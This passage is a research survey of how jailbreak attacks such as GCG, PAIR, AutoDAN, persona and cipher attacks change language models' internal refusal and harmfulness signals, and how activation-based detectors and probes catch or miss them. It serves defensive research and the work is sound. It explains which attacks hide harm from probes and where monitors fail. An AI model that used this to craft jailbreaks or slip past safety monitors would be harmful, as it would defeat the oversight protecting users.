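Kirch and colleagues tested whether the probes had found features that affect compliance by using them to alter activations while the models responded to 100 plainly worded harmful requests. With a linear probe, they shifted the activations along its weight vector. A non-linear probe has no single direction, so they adjusted the activations in small steps to raise or lower the probe's prediction of jailbreak success. They kept only settings that left MMLU scores almost unchanged.

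Without intervention, the models complied with 21% of requests on average. Pushing towards success with the MLP probe raised this to 41%, and pushing towards failure lowered it to 4.8%. The linear probe had weaker effects, raising compliance to 27.8% and lowering it to 15.2%. Fine-tuning the models on the same data lowered compliance to 11.8%.

Kirch and colleagues take the MLP probe's advantage as evidence that models encode jailbreak success non-linearly. But those probes used activations averaged over all layers. When the researchers repeated the test with probes trained on a single middle layer, the linear probe had the larger effect in both directions. It moved compliance to 33.4% and 13.2%, while the MLP probe moved it to 22.0% and 16.2%. The second test did not require the model to keep its MMLU scores, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable, but the case for non-linear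 features looks weaker.

### Seven attacks, followed through layers and components

*JailbreakScope* covers seven attacks on five Llama and Vicuna models. It trains probes at each layer to separate harmful from safe prompts, then applies them to jailbreaks. In Llama 2 7B, the probes classified most jailbreaks as safe in about the first ten layers. This is weak evidence of a common mechanism, because the probes became highly accurate only around layer 10. The attacks differed in later layers, where the probes still classified DeepInception, ReNeLLM and CodeChameleon as safe but classified AutoDAN and PAIR as harmful by the end.

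The researchers also found one attention head that pushes the output towards refusal words such as "Sorry", and another that pushes it towards affirmative words such as "Sure". The table gives both heads' readings in Llama 2 7B. A value of 1 is the average on plain harmful prompts for the refusal head, and the average on safe prompts for the affirmation head.

| Prompt | Method | Affirmation head | Refusal head |
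|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | No attack | 1.00 | −0.08 |
| Plain harmful | No attack | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| DeepInception | Nested fictional scenes | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| ReNeLLM | Rewriting, then embedding in another task | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| CodeChameleon | Encryption within a coding task | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| GCG | Optimised suffix | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| PAIR | Repeated rewording by another model | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| GPTFuzz | Variations on human-written templates | 0.07 | 0.28 |
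| AutoDAN | Readable prompts evolved by a search | 0.02 | 0.76 |

In *JailbreakScope*'s figures for Llama 2 7B, only three of the seven attacks clearly both weakened the refusal head and activated the affirmation head. GCG and PAIR activated the affirmation head but left the refusal head at full strength, while GPTFuzz and AutoDAN weakened the refusal head but hardly activated the affirmation head. These results don't fully support the paper's conclusion that all the attacks suppress refusal and strengthen affirmation to different degrees.

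The same attack can also work differently on different models. ReNeLLM reduced the refusal head's reading to 0.04 in Llama 2 13B but left it at 1.00 in Vicuna 7B.

Prompts that the probes scored as safer also tended to shift the two heads further towards affirmation, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.79 across the five models. *JailbreakScope* treats this as a general link between representations and components. However, the two measures are not independent, because the researchers identified the heads using words they had chosen with the probes' directions.

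In some successful jailbreaks, the model refused at first and then complied. In one AutoDAN example, the refusal head was strongly active at the start of the reply, but its activity faded after the first few words of apology. A probe applied to the activations at the end of that prompt could correctly predict a refusal and still miss the jailbreak.

### Stopping an attack is different from recognising it

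The results of Ball and colleagues and of Kirch and colleagues can both be right. The earlier toy model refuses whenever the first two entries of an activation add up to more than 5. A plain harmful request gives $(3, 4, 1)$, so the model refuses. Attack A changes the activation to $(0, 4, 1)$ and attack B changes it to $(3, 1, 1)$. Both totals are 4, so both attacks work.

The jailbreak vector for A is $(-3, 0, 0)$. Subtracting it from B's activation gives $(6, 1, 1)$, which raises the total to 7 and restores the refusal. A's vector therefore stops B, even though the two attacks changed different entries. A detector trained on A to look for a low first entry would miss B, because B's first entry is the same as in the refused request.

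The real vectors overlap more than these two, which are at right angles, but a cosine similarity of 0.6 still means that only 36% of one vector's squared length lies along the other. Subtracting a vector that points away from harmfulness also pushes the model towards refusal in general, and a strong enough push could stop almost any jailbreak. Kirch and colleagues' MLP probes show the same gap between control and recognition, since they could strongly change compliance but classified unfamiliar attacks poorly.

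The studies also differ in which prompts they compare. A jailbreak vector is the difference between prompts with and without an attack, so it includes signs of a jailbreak attempt that are unrelated to whether the attempt succeeds. Kirch and colleagues used probes to distinguish successful attempts from failed ones. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) reports that a simple classifier can separate jailbreak prompts from benign ones using early layers. Many attacks could share such a trace and still succeed for different reasons.

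The choice of attacks probably explains little of the disagreement, because both studies drew heavily on the same 2023 collection. The difference in models may explain more of it. Ball and colleagues' main results come from older models on which many attacks succeed most of the time. In Kirch and colleagues' newer models, the typical attack succeeded on 2% to 26% of requests.

Labelling errors also matter more when successes are rare. If 5% of attacks truly succeed and a grader wrongly marks 2% of the failures as successes, more than a quarter of the labelled successes are false. Kirch and colleagues report that their grader agreed well with human judgements, but error rates can be high for particular attacks. On Qwen, automated judges gave an 86% success rate to an attack that splits the request into pieces, but when Ball and colleagues read the replies, they found that the model often just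 repeated the question.

*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) recommends measuring how often a probe flags replies that a judge has labelled harmful. This prevents researchers from crediting the probe for catching attacks that would have failed anyway.

### Which attacks hide the harm?

Persona attacks seem to lower the refusal signal more than the harmfulness signal. DAN did so in *HARC*, and the evil confidant persona lowered the harmfulness signal relatively little in Qwen 1.5 14B. Attacks that disguise the request are more likely to hide the harm too, as CodeAttack did in *HARC*. CodeChameleon, which also uses code, looked safe at every layer in *JailbreakScope*.

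*HARC* and *JailbreakScope* appear to disagree about PAIR, probably because they measured different things. PAIR prompts looked less harmful than ordinary harmless requests in *HARC* but clearly harmful in the late layers in *JailbreakScope*. *HARC* measured harmfulness at the end of the instruction, while *JailbreakScope* used the last token of the whole prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations reflect refusal. Two of *JailbreakScope*'s three kinds of probe also had directions that corresponded to words such as "Sure" and "cannot", which suggests that these probes tracked refusal. If so, the studies agree, because *HARC* also found a high refusal signal for PAIR at the end of the prompt.

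Suffix attacks are harder to classify. The suffix that Arditi and colleagues studied in Qwen 1.8B sharply reduced the refusal signal, but a GCG suffix left the refusal head fully active in Llama 2 7B. The difference could come from the models or from the suffixes. Other heads in Llama may also have stopped contributing to the refusal signal while this one continued.

Names such as "role-play" cover several techniques. A single role-play prompt may contain a persona, a fictional scenario and closing instructions on how to answer. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) varies these parts separately while keeping the request fixed, which is a better way to find out which part weakens which signal.

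### One jailbroken state or several?

The evidence suggests that different jailbreaks can leave a model in different internal states before it begins to reply. A model about to comply can have a high or low harmfulness signal and a high or low refusal signal, depending on the attack and the model. *TERM* (2026) plotted activations from Llama 3.1 8B in two dimensions and found no single region containing all the jailbreak families. Some families formed their own clusters, and others overlapped with benign prompts. However, reducing thousands of dimensions to two can hide a real boundary, and *TERM* treats the plots as illustrations rather than measurements.

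Kumar and Ahuja argue that the same attack strategy may work differently for requests about violence and cyberattacks, so they look for a separate explanation of each successful prompt. Kirch and colleagues are more cautious about the differences, noting that a universal feature might exist in a form their probes could not detect.

*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) finds that a jailbreak is more likely to work on a second model if the two models represent prompts similarly. This helps explain why one prompt can break several models, but it doesn't show that different kinds of jailbreak, such as personas and ciphers, have the same effect inside any one model.

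Different jailbreaks may produce more similar activations once the model starts to comply. *HARC* found this for DAN and PAIR, though not fully for CodeAttack. A detector that reads activations during the reply may therefore need to learn fewer patterns than one that reads them only during the prompt. But it would detect harmful output rather than jailbreaks, since the activations would probably look much the same if the model complied with a plain harmful request.

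## How do detectors read a jailbreak from activations?

Different jailbreaks weaken different signals, so a detector's success depends on which activations it reads and what it compares them with. The simplest detectors take one activation from near the end of the prompt and compare it with activations from known harmful and harmless requests. More elaborate ones track activations across layers and tokens, and a few do not use a refusal direction.

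### From activations to an alarm

Researchers build most of these detectors in four steps:

1. They choose the layers and token positions to read.
2. They collect prompts with labels. The labels are usually "harmful" and "harmless", because labelling a jailbreak's success requires running the model and grading its reply.
3. They fit a rule that turns the activations into a score.
4. They choose a threshold, and the detector flags any prompt that scores above it.

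*Reactivating Alignment* (2026) uses a simple version of this method. The score is the projection onto the refusal direction, averaged over several passages related to the user's intention. The threshold is two standard deviations above the average score of benign prompts, so about 97.5% of benign prompts should fall below it.

This holds only if the scores follow a bell curve and the service's users write prompts like those in the benign sample. Suppose the sample has an average score of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, which puts the threshold at 2.0. If programmers who ask about killing processes average 1.6 with the same standard deviation, the detector would flag about 21% of their harmless prompts.

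### An illustration with two scores

The scores below are invented to show how the choice of rule matters. Both run from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.5 counts as high.

| Prompt | Harmfulness score | Refusal score | Model's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bread recipe | 0.1 | 0.1 | Answers |
| How to kill a frozen program | 0.2 | 0.7 | Refuses |
| Guide to hacking an exam, asked plainly | 0.9 | 0.9 | Refuses |
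| The same guide, requested through a persona | 0.8 | 0.2 | Complies |

A detector that flags high refusal scores misses the jailbreak and wrongly flags the prompt about the frozen program. A detector that flags high harmfulness scores catches both exam-hacking prompts and flags neither of the harmless ones. A detector that requires both high harmfulness and low refusal flags only the persona prompt.

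A linear probe could subtract the refusal score from the harmfulness score, which gives 0.6 for the persona prompt and zero or less for the others. But it would need examples of successful jailbreaks in its training data to learn to weight the scores this way.

All three rules would miss a CodeAttack prompt, which scores low on both measures. *HARC* found these low scores at every layer where its directions were distinct, so moving the detector to another of those layers would not help.

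### Comparing a prompt with known clusters

Latent Guard, Zhao and colleagues' detector, relies on harmfulness alone. It classifies a prompt as harmful if the activation at the last token of the instruction is closer to the cluster of refused harmful requests than to the cluster of accepted harmless ones. It needs labelled examples for the two clusters but no separate language model.

Zhao and colleagues tested Latent Guard on prompts that had jailbroken the model through adversarial suffixes, persuasion or prompt templates. They also included harmful requests that the model had accepted without a jailbreak, and harmless ones that it had refused. The baseline was Llama Guard 3 8B, a language model trained to classify unsafe text. Latent Guard's results were comparable or better across the types of jailbreak. The gap was especially large for persuasion prompts on Qwen2, where they report 75%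 accuracy for Latent Guard and 17.8% for Llama Guard 3.

Every persuasion prompt in this test was harmful, so accuracy is the share of prompts flagged, and a detector that flagged everything would score 100%. Latent Guard did well on the refused harmless requests, which provide some check on false alarms. But these are only one kind of harmless request, and the 75% accuracy comes without a false positive rate for ordinary use.

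*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) compares 38 ways of reading harm from 15 open models with the models' own refusals, at equal false alarm rates. Readings that were independent of the model's decision to refuse caught no more harmful reworded prompts than the refusals did. A classifier using only sentence embeddings of the text matched these readings when trained on the same examples.

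Some readings caught more, but all of them were refusal directions and therefore tied to the model's decision. They caught more because they also flagged requests that the model almost refused. Suppose a model refuses whenever its projection onto the refusal direction exceeds 5, and a reworded request reaches 4.5. The model answers, but a monitor with a threshold of 4 still flags the request. Such a monitor can be useful, but it isn't an independent check on the model's decision because it applies a lower threshold to the same signal.

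Both results can be right. Zhao and colleagues tested jailbreaks that had already succeeded, so the model's refusals would have caught none of them. On a mixture of successful and failed attacks, a harmfulness monitor could catch some prompts that the model accepts but miss just as many that the model refuses, and the monitor and the refusals would then catch the same number. An operator who keeps the model's refusals in place cares most about the prompts that only the monitor catches.

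### Projections plus a non-linear classifier

Goren, Katz and Wolf (2026), in *AlignTree*, combine the refusal direction with classifiers that can pick up other signs of harm. Their detector, also called AlignTree, works as follows:

1. It projects the last token's activation at every layer onto a refusal direction found by Arditi and colleagues' method.
2. It applies support vector machines to the first three and last five tokens of the prompt. Each of these classifiers draws a boundary between harmful and harmless activations at one layer and position, and the boundary can be curved.
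3. It passes the projections and the classifiers' estimated probabilities of harm to a random forest, which combines the predictions of 50 small decision trees.

AlignTree has one classifier for each layer and position, but it keeps only those that were most accurate on validation data. It keeps half as many classifiers as the model has layers, so for Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, it keeps 16 of 256. The forest therefore receives 48 numbers for each prompt: 32 projections and 16 probabilities.

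To set the threshold, Goren and colleagues maximise

$$F_\beta = (1 + \beta^2)\,\frac{P R}{\beta^2 P + R},$$

where the precision $P$ is the share of alarms that are correct and the recall $R$ is the share of harmful prompts caught. They set $\beta$ to 0.2, which gives far more weight to precision. A threshold with 99% precision and 70% recall scores about 0.97, while one with 90% precision and 95% recall scores only 0.90. For Qwen 2.5 7B, this method gave a threshold of 0.88. A threshold chosen on a validation set with many attacks will have lower precision in a service where attacks are rare.

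Goren and colleagues tested AlignTree on nine models. In Qwen 2.5 0.5B, it lowered the success rate of PAIR attacks from 51% to 6% and that of requests to write malware from 91% to 4%. In the much larger Gemma 3 12B, these rates fell from 36% to 10% and from 24% to 10%. AlignTree was less effective against PromptInject, a set of prompts that tell the model to ignore its earlier instructions. It lowered their success rate from 50% to 41% in Qwen and from 50% to 40% in Gemma.

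AutoDefense, in which several language-model agents discuss whether a reply is harmful, stopped all the PromptInject attacks in Qwen and all but 5% in Gemma. Goren and colleagues count about 20 additional model runs for AutoDefense and none for AlignTree. AutoDefense also refused up to 8% of harmless questions in Qwen, while AlignTree refused none.

The training data for AlignTree's random forest included PAIR and AutoDAN attacks, so its results on new prompts from these attacks measure how well it recognises familiar methods. The harmless test questions came from four benchmarks of common sense and science, which contain little that resembles an attack. XSTest, a harder test of false alarms, was used for training instead.

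The success rates also reflect the model's own refusals, so they are not detection rates. For example, no AutoDAN prompt succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B even without a defence, so the zero success rate with AlignTree doesn't show whether the detector works.

### What the last token leaves out

Many probes read only the activations at the last token of the prompt. *Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) tested probes of this kind on three models. These probes follow the design of SafeSwitch, a two-stage system in which a probe controls whether a second component, which produces refusals, is activated. If the probe misses a harmful request, that component stays off.

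Doda trained the probes on plain harmful prompts and benign ones, then tested them on new harmful requests, both plain and wrapped in jailbreak templates, and on harmless prompts from XSTest. The table gives the percentage of prompts flagged. It also includes results for a model of the whole prompt, which Doda calls a trajectory diagnostic.

| Prompts and method | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | OLMo 3 7B |
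|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests, last-token probe | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| Same requests in jailbreak templates, last-token probe | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Same requests in jailbreak templates, trajectory model | 98.1% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts, last-token probe | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts, trajectory model | 9.5% | 15.0% | 6.0% |

A lower threshold would catch some of the jailbreaks the probes missed, but it would also cause more false alarms, which are already frequent. Larger probes did not reliably help either. The original probes compress each activation to 64 numbers before classifying it. When Doda increased this to 1,024, detection of the wrapped requests rose to 78.0% in Llama but fell to 55.7% in OLMo.

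The probes seem to measure the wrong directions in activation space for these attacks. Doda took the average difference between missed jailbreaks and benign prompts and found that 2.4% to 3.5% of its squared length lay in the part of the space that the probe uses, compared with 9.0% to 12.6% for the difference between harmful and benign training prompts. Token position may be part of the reason, since Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the end of the whole prompt reflect refusal more than harmfulness.

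Doda next applied the same probes to earlier tokens. Among the missed jailbreaks, Doda could locate the original harmful request in 87 prompts for Llama, 65 for Mistral and 127 for OLMo. In every one, the probe's score was high somewhere within the request but low at the last token.

When detectors flagged a prompt if any of its tokens scored highly, they caught every jailbreak but also flagged every harmless XSTest prompt. In Llama, those harmless prompts had an average score of 0.229 at the last token and 0.998 at their highest-scoring token.

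The trajectory model looks at how the activations change instead. It first compresses each token's activation to 64 numbers. Two hidden Markov models then estimate how likely the sequence is. Such a model assumes that a sequence moves between a few unobserved states, here two, each with its own typical activations. One was fitted to harmful prompts and the other to benign prompts. The score for a prompt $z_{1:T}$ of $T$ tokens is

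$$s = \frac{1}{T}\big[\log p_{\text{harmful}}(z_{1:T}) - \log p_{\text{benign}}(z_{1:T})\big].$$

If a ten-token prompt has a log-probability of −200 under the harmful model and −230 under the benign one, the score is 3, so the sequence looks more like a harmful prompt. Dividing by the number of tokens, $T$, keeps long prompts from getting extreme scores because of their length.

The trajectory model detected 236 of the 250 jailbreaks that the last-token probe had missed in Llama, 106 of 118 in Mistral and 310 of 328 in OLMo, although its training data contained no jailbreaks. But the XSTest prompts are short questions, while the jailbreaks are wrapped in templates. Doda did not test harmless requests in the same templates, so the model could be responding partly to the templates themselves. Doda presents the model as a way to diagnose the probes' failures, not as a finished detector, and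 leaves tests that control for prompt length to future work.

### Tracing refusal along the prompt

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, also found that the last token can be a poor place to look. Like Tan, they patched activations between prompts that differ in one word, here requests to make a bomb or a cake. But they copied activations from the harmful prompt into the harmless one, three adjacent layers at a time, to see which were enough to make the model refuse the cake request.

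Across 40 pairs, the effect was strong at the harmful word and, in the middle layers, at the token just after it. It then weakened and partly recovered at the last token. Hu and colleagues call this pattern across layers and tokens the refusal trajectory. In a larger test on Llama 3.2 3B, copying activations from the token just after the harmful word caused refusals more than 60% of the time at the best layers, compared with about 30% for the last token. The test shows that these activations can cause a refusal, but not that a refusal requires them.

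The early part of the trajectory comes before any adversarial suffix, so it remains even if the suffix suppresses the refusal signal at the end. This reasoning does not apply to a role-play introduction, because text placed before the request can change how the model represents the request.

SALO (Sparse Activation Localization Operator) is a detector that reads the activations of every prompt token in a band of middle layers, such as layers 10 to 20 in Qwen 2.5 7B. It treats these activations as a grid of layers and tokens and slides small filters across the grid, each spanning three layers and two, three or five tokens. It keeps each filter's strongest response anywhere in the prompt and combines these into a score.

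Taking the maximum response works for SALO but failed for Doda's probes, probably because they were trained differently. Doda's probes were trained only on last tokens, so their training didn't discourage high scores elsewhere in a harmless prompt. SALO takes the maximum during both training and detection, so its training penalises filters that respond strongly anywhere in a harmless prompt.

Hu and colleagues trained SALO on about 5,500 prompts from two general safety datasets, after removing known jailbreaks. They set the threshold to give a 10% false positive rate on XSTest. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts detected at that threshold. The last-token direction is a difference in means computed from the same training data.

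| Model | Detector | Plain requests | Prefill | GCG | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Last-token direction | 50.4% | 42.3% | 0.0% | 61.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Linear probe | 99.0% | 96.5% | 82.9% | 99.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | SALO | 99.0% | 99.4% | 88.3% | 98.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Last-token direction | 13.3% | 16.9% | 0.4% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Linear probe | 93.4% | 87.3% | 64.2% | 98.8% |
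| Llama 3.1 8B | SALO | 98.3% | 98.8% | 85.4% | 100.0% |
| Mistral 7B | Linear probe | 98.7% | 68.1% | 71.0% | 32.0% |
| Mistral 7B | SALO | 99.0% | 99.4% | 96.5% | 98.8% |

The last-token direction caught almost no GCG attacks, even though it separated ordinary harmful and harmless prompts well, with an AUC on XSTest of 0.93 in Qwen and 0.90 in Llama. SALO outperformed the linear probe by a lot in Mistral but only slightly in Qwen. A filter that flags improbable text did better than SALO on GCG attacks, catching 100% of them in all three models, but it missed nearly all other attacks in Mistral.

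Without any defence, 71% of the GCG prompts failed against Qwen and 88% failed against Llama, so many of the attacks SALO detected would have failed anyway.

The shape of the trajectory seems to matter less than the search across all tokens. For Llama, Hu and colleagues replaced the filters with ones that read a single layer and token at a time. Detection of GCG fell from 85.4% to 80.0%, but results for the other attacks changed by two percentage points or less. Averaging over a long prompt can hide a strong signal at one or two tokens, and when they averaged the filter responses instead of taking the strongest one, detection of AutoDAN fell from 100% to zero.

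Attacks designed with full knowledge of SALO lowered its detection rate from 98.6% to 84.3% on 70 requests to Qwen, but Qwen could no longer interpret many of the altered prompts. Only one prompt produced a harmful reply without being detected, and it asked for a review of a product the writer had never used. This is encouraging, but the attack ran for only 50 optimisation steps, so a more persistent attacker might do better.

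SALO also depends on the model recognising the harm. If a request is encoded and the model does not decode it, there may be no refusal trajectory to find. Hu and colleagues suggest decoding such prompts first or adding a separate text filter.

### Entropy in the prompt and in the reply

A detector can also measure how uncertain the model is. *What Intermediate Layers Know* applies the logit lens, which converts an activation from an intermediate layer directly into probabilities for the next token, skipping the remaining layers. The uncertainty at token $t$ is the entropy

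$$H_t = -\sum_v p_t(v)\log p_t(v),$$

where $p_t(v)$ is the probability of vocabulary item $v$. Entropy is zero when one item has all the probability and highest when every item is equally likely.

The detector scores how entropy changes from token to token. One score, called monotonicity, is the share of steps that go in the direction typical of harmful prompts. For example, if entropy typically falls on harmful prompts, the sequence 5, 4, 4.5, 3 scores 0.67 because two of its three steps go down. Entropy on harmful prompts typically fell in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B but rose in Gemma 7B, so even this method needs some labelled prompts for each model.

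The paper compared three sets of harmful prompts with two sets of ordinary harmless ones, using activations from about two thirds of the way through each model. Monotonicity had an average AUC of 0.94 in Llama and Qwen and 0.76 in Gemma. Average entropy was less consistent, with AUCs from 0.62 to 0.89 across the models on one of these comparisons. But when the harmless prompts were written to resemble harmful ones, monotonicity's average AUC fell below 0.5 in every model, meaning that the harmless prompts tended to score higher than the harmful ones.

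This suggests that the score reflects how a prompt is written more than whether it is harmful. The Llama and Gemma models were base versions without chat training, so their signal is unlikely to come from learned refusals. The paper does not compare the score with simple measures such as prompt length. It describes its target as jailbreak attempts, but its harmful prompts came from AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, which mostly state their requests plainly.

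*TERM* uses a different kind of entropy, attention entropy, which is low when a token attends mainly to a few earlier tokens and high when its attention is spread widely. TERM measures this entropy at the end of the prompt, then checks whether it rises during the reply. Comparing each reply with its own prompt helps because some harmless prompts produce widely spread attention.

For each new token, TERM converts the rise into a value $\eta_t$ between 0 and 1, then updates a running signal $C_t$ and a scaling factor $\omega_t$:

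$$C_t = \rho\, C_{t-1} + (1 - \rho)\,\eta_t, \qquad \omega_t = \max(-1,\; 1 - \beta C_t).$$

Here $\rho$ sets how long past values count and $\beta$ sets the strength of the response. TERM multiplies what one layer adds to the residual stream by $\omega_t$, which has a much larger effect when $\eta_t$ stays high than when it rises briefly. With $\rho = 0.9$ and $\beta = 2$, a single token with $\eta_t = 1$ raises $C_t$ to 0.1 and lowers $\omega_t$ to 0.8. After ten such tokens, $C_t$ is about 0.65 and $\omega_t$ is about −0.3, which reverses the layer's contribution.

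Across seven types of jailbreak, the average share of attacks stopped rose from 38.1% to 97.0% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 30.3% to 89.3% in Gemma 2 9B. Both models also refused fewer harmless prompts, with Llama's rate falling from 5.6% to 1.4%. Without the comparison with the prompt, Llama refused 77.8% of harmless prompts, and without the running signal it refused 83.4%. The benefit was much smaller in some other models, such as Qwen3 8B, where the share of attacks stopped rose only from 66.7% to 68.4%.

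These results show that the intervention works, but they don't show that $C_t$ detects jailbreaks. *TERM* says that the signal is not a label of harmfulness, because harmless replies can also cause a sustained rise in it. In Llama, the intervention moved activations towards refusal on GCG prompts but away from it on harmless XSTest prompts. The paper reports AUCs close to 1 for attention entropy at the best layers, but only for separating harmful requests from school mathematics problems, which differ in many ways besides harm.

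### Finding patterns with tensor decomposition

*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* does not choose a direction or a token in advance. For each layer, it stacks the activations of many prompts into a three-dimensional block of numbers, called a tensor, indexed by prompt $n$, token position $t$ and activation entry $k$. It then approximates the block with 20 patterns:

$$X_{ntk} \approx \sum_{r=1}^{20} a_{nr}\, b_{tr}\, c_{kr}.$$

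The value $a_{nr}$ gives the strength of pattern $r$ in prompt $n$, while $b_{tr}$ and $c_{kr}$ describe where the pattern appears along the prompt and within the activation. This reduces each prompt to 20 numbers, which a simple classifier uses to distinguish jailbreak prompts from benign ones.

The classifiers worked in all eight models tested, including ones without safety training and Mamba, which is not a transformer. A jailbreak can't suppress refusal in a model that never learned to refuse, so the classifiers probably relied on how jailbreak prompts are written. Most of the prompts gave the model a persona or told it to ignore its rules, and none used optimised attacks such as GCG or PAIR.

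The paper also used the classifiers to interfere with jailbreaks in a version of Llama 3.1 8B whose refusal behaviour had been removed. For each prompt, the model skipped every layer whose classifier gave a jailbreak probability above 0.7. This prevented harmful replies to 78 of 100 jailbreak prompts and disrupted the replies to 6 of 100 benign ones. Skipping only the attention parts was less effective, stopping 61 jailbreaks and disrupting 8 benign replies.

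Incoherent replies to jailbreak prompts counted as successes, so the 78 successes include cases where skipping layers damaged the model's output. The test prompts also came from the same collection as the training jailbreaks. Even so, most of the 22 failures were persona prompts, which were common in training.

### What each detector can report

Most of these detectors were trained on harmful and harmless prompts, and several studies then measured how many harmful replies still got through. None of the detectors were trained to separate successful jailbreaks from failed ones, unlike the probes from Kirch and colleagues.

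| Detector or defence | What it reads | When it can fire | Target in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard | Similarity to harmful and harmless clusters at the end of the instruction | Before the reply | Harmful requests, including those in successful jailbreaks |
| AlignTree | Refusal projections at the last token and classifiers at up to eight tokens | Before the reply | Harmful requests and jailbreak attempts, scored by how many succeeded |
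| Last-token probe | Activation at the end of the prompt | Before the reply | Harmful requests, plain and in jailbreak attempts |
| Doda's trajectory model | Sequence of activations across the user's tokens | Before the reply | Harmful requests in jailbreak attempts |
| SALO | Strongest local patterns across middle layers and all tokens | Before the reply | Harmful requests, plain and in jailbreak attempts |
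| Entropy trend | Change in next-token uncertainty along the prompt | Before the reply | Harmful requests, mostly plain |
| TERM | Rise in attention entropy compared with the prompt | During the reply | Jailbreak attempts, scored by how many it stopped |
| Tensor decomposition | Strength of 20 patterns in each layer | Before the reply | Jailbreak attempts |

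## Do the detectors work on data and attacks they were not trained on?

Detectors usually do worse on unfamiliar data, and some miss nearly every harmful request. One likely reason is that the harmful and harmless prompts in a training set often come from different collections, which also differ in style, length and vocabulary. A probe can score well on familiar data by relying on any of these differences instead of on harmfulness. Out-of-distribution tests check whether the probe has learned something more general by using sources or attack types absent from training. Kirch and colleagues' probes often failed such tests on unfamiliar jailbreaks, and other probes fail even on plainly worded requests.

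### From 99% to 7.5%

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested probes on seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Each probe was a support vector machine that read the last token's activation in the last layer. They trained each probe on one dataset of harmful prompts and one of harmless prompts. On new prompts from the same two datasets, the probes were consistently more than 98% accurate.

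They then tried the probes on other datasets. For this test, the harmless training prompts came from Alpaca and the harmful ones from either ForbiddenQuestions or BeaverTailsEval. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Harmful training set | Familiar datasets | Dolly (all harmless) | HarmBench (all harmful) | AdvBench (all harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.2% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
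| Llama 3.1 8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 86.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.6% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 89.8% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 84.0% | 30.5% | 43.4% |

Accuracy on HarmBench and AdvBench is the share of harmful requests that the probe flagged. On Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions, it is the share of harmless prompts that the probe did not flag. The probe was not reliably more accurate on larger models.

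Choosing another layer did not solve the problem either. On AdvBench, probes were 23% to 33% accurate on the first layer and 32% to 46% accurate on a middle layer. On familiar datasets, first-layer probes were 94% to 98% accurate, even though the model has barely begun to process the prompt there, so telling these datasets apart evidently takes little understanding of a request.

### Words and phrasing

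To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues first compared them with naive Bayes classifiers, which only count words and short phrases. On familiar datasets, these classifiers were 84% to 100% accurate, and mostly above 95%. Vocabulary is therefore enough to separate the datasets, but this doesn't prove that the probes use it. There are also no results for the naive Bayes classifiers on new datasets.

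In the next experiment, GPT-4o rewrote each harmful request as a harmless one with the same structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the harmful dataset flagged 63% to 92% of the harmless rewrites. Some of these rewrites may have been odd sentences, because GPT-4o had instructions to use words that sounded or looked like the originals. One suggested replacement for "launder money" was "lauder clothes". A probe that flags such a sentence might be reacting to words that look like a misspelled harmful request.

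GPT-4o then rephrased the harmless rewrites, and the probes let through 83% to 100% of the new versions. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the phrasing had caused the false alarms. They did not rephrase the harmful originals in the same way, which would have helped show whether the probes respond mainly to phrasing or to harm as well.

The probes also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's harmless prompts, which contain alarming words.

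The models did much better than the probes when Wang and colleagues asked them directly whether a prompt was harmful. Three models were right on at least 96.5% of the prompts in each of four datasets. These datasets are easy, since their harmful requests are mostly blunt and their harmless ones ordinary, but the result suggests that the models could recognise harm that the probes missed.

### Is the probe or its threshold at fault?

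Wang and colleagues blame probing itself for the poor results, but there could be a narrower explanation, although this analysis is not theirs. Their main probes read a single token in the final layer, were trained on one harmful and one harmless dataset, and used a fixed threshold. The probe's accuracy was high on Dolly's harmless prompts and low on HarmBench's harmful ones, which means it labelled nearly every new prompt harmless. That could happen if all the scores had shifted downwards. The harmful prompts might still score higher than the harmless ones, as they did with Kirch and colleagues' probes, and a new threshold would then help.

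The AUC would show whether the ranking survived, but Wang and colleagues report only accuracy. The Llama 3.1 8B probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged 7.5% of HarmBench and 5.8% of Dolly. Those two figures allow any AUC between

$$0.075 \times (1 - 0.058) \approx 0.07 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 - 0.058 \times (1 - 0.075) \approx 0.95.$$

The lower value applies if the flagged HarmBench requests outscore only the unflagged Dolly prompts, and the unflagged requests outscore no Dolly prompts. The upper value applies if the flagged requests outscore every Dolly prompt, and the unflagged requests outscore all but the flagged Dolly prompts. The detector could therefore be ranking the HarmBench requests above the Dolly prompts very well or very badly.

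At its current threshold, this probe flags 7.5% of HarmBench and 5.8% of Dolly. Lowering the threshold to catch more of HarmBench would also flag more of Dolly, so even with an excellent ranking the probe would not be useful where false alarms must be rare. A threshold that is too high also can't explain the false alarms on XSTest and the harmless rewrites.

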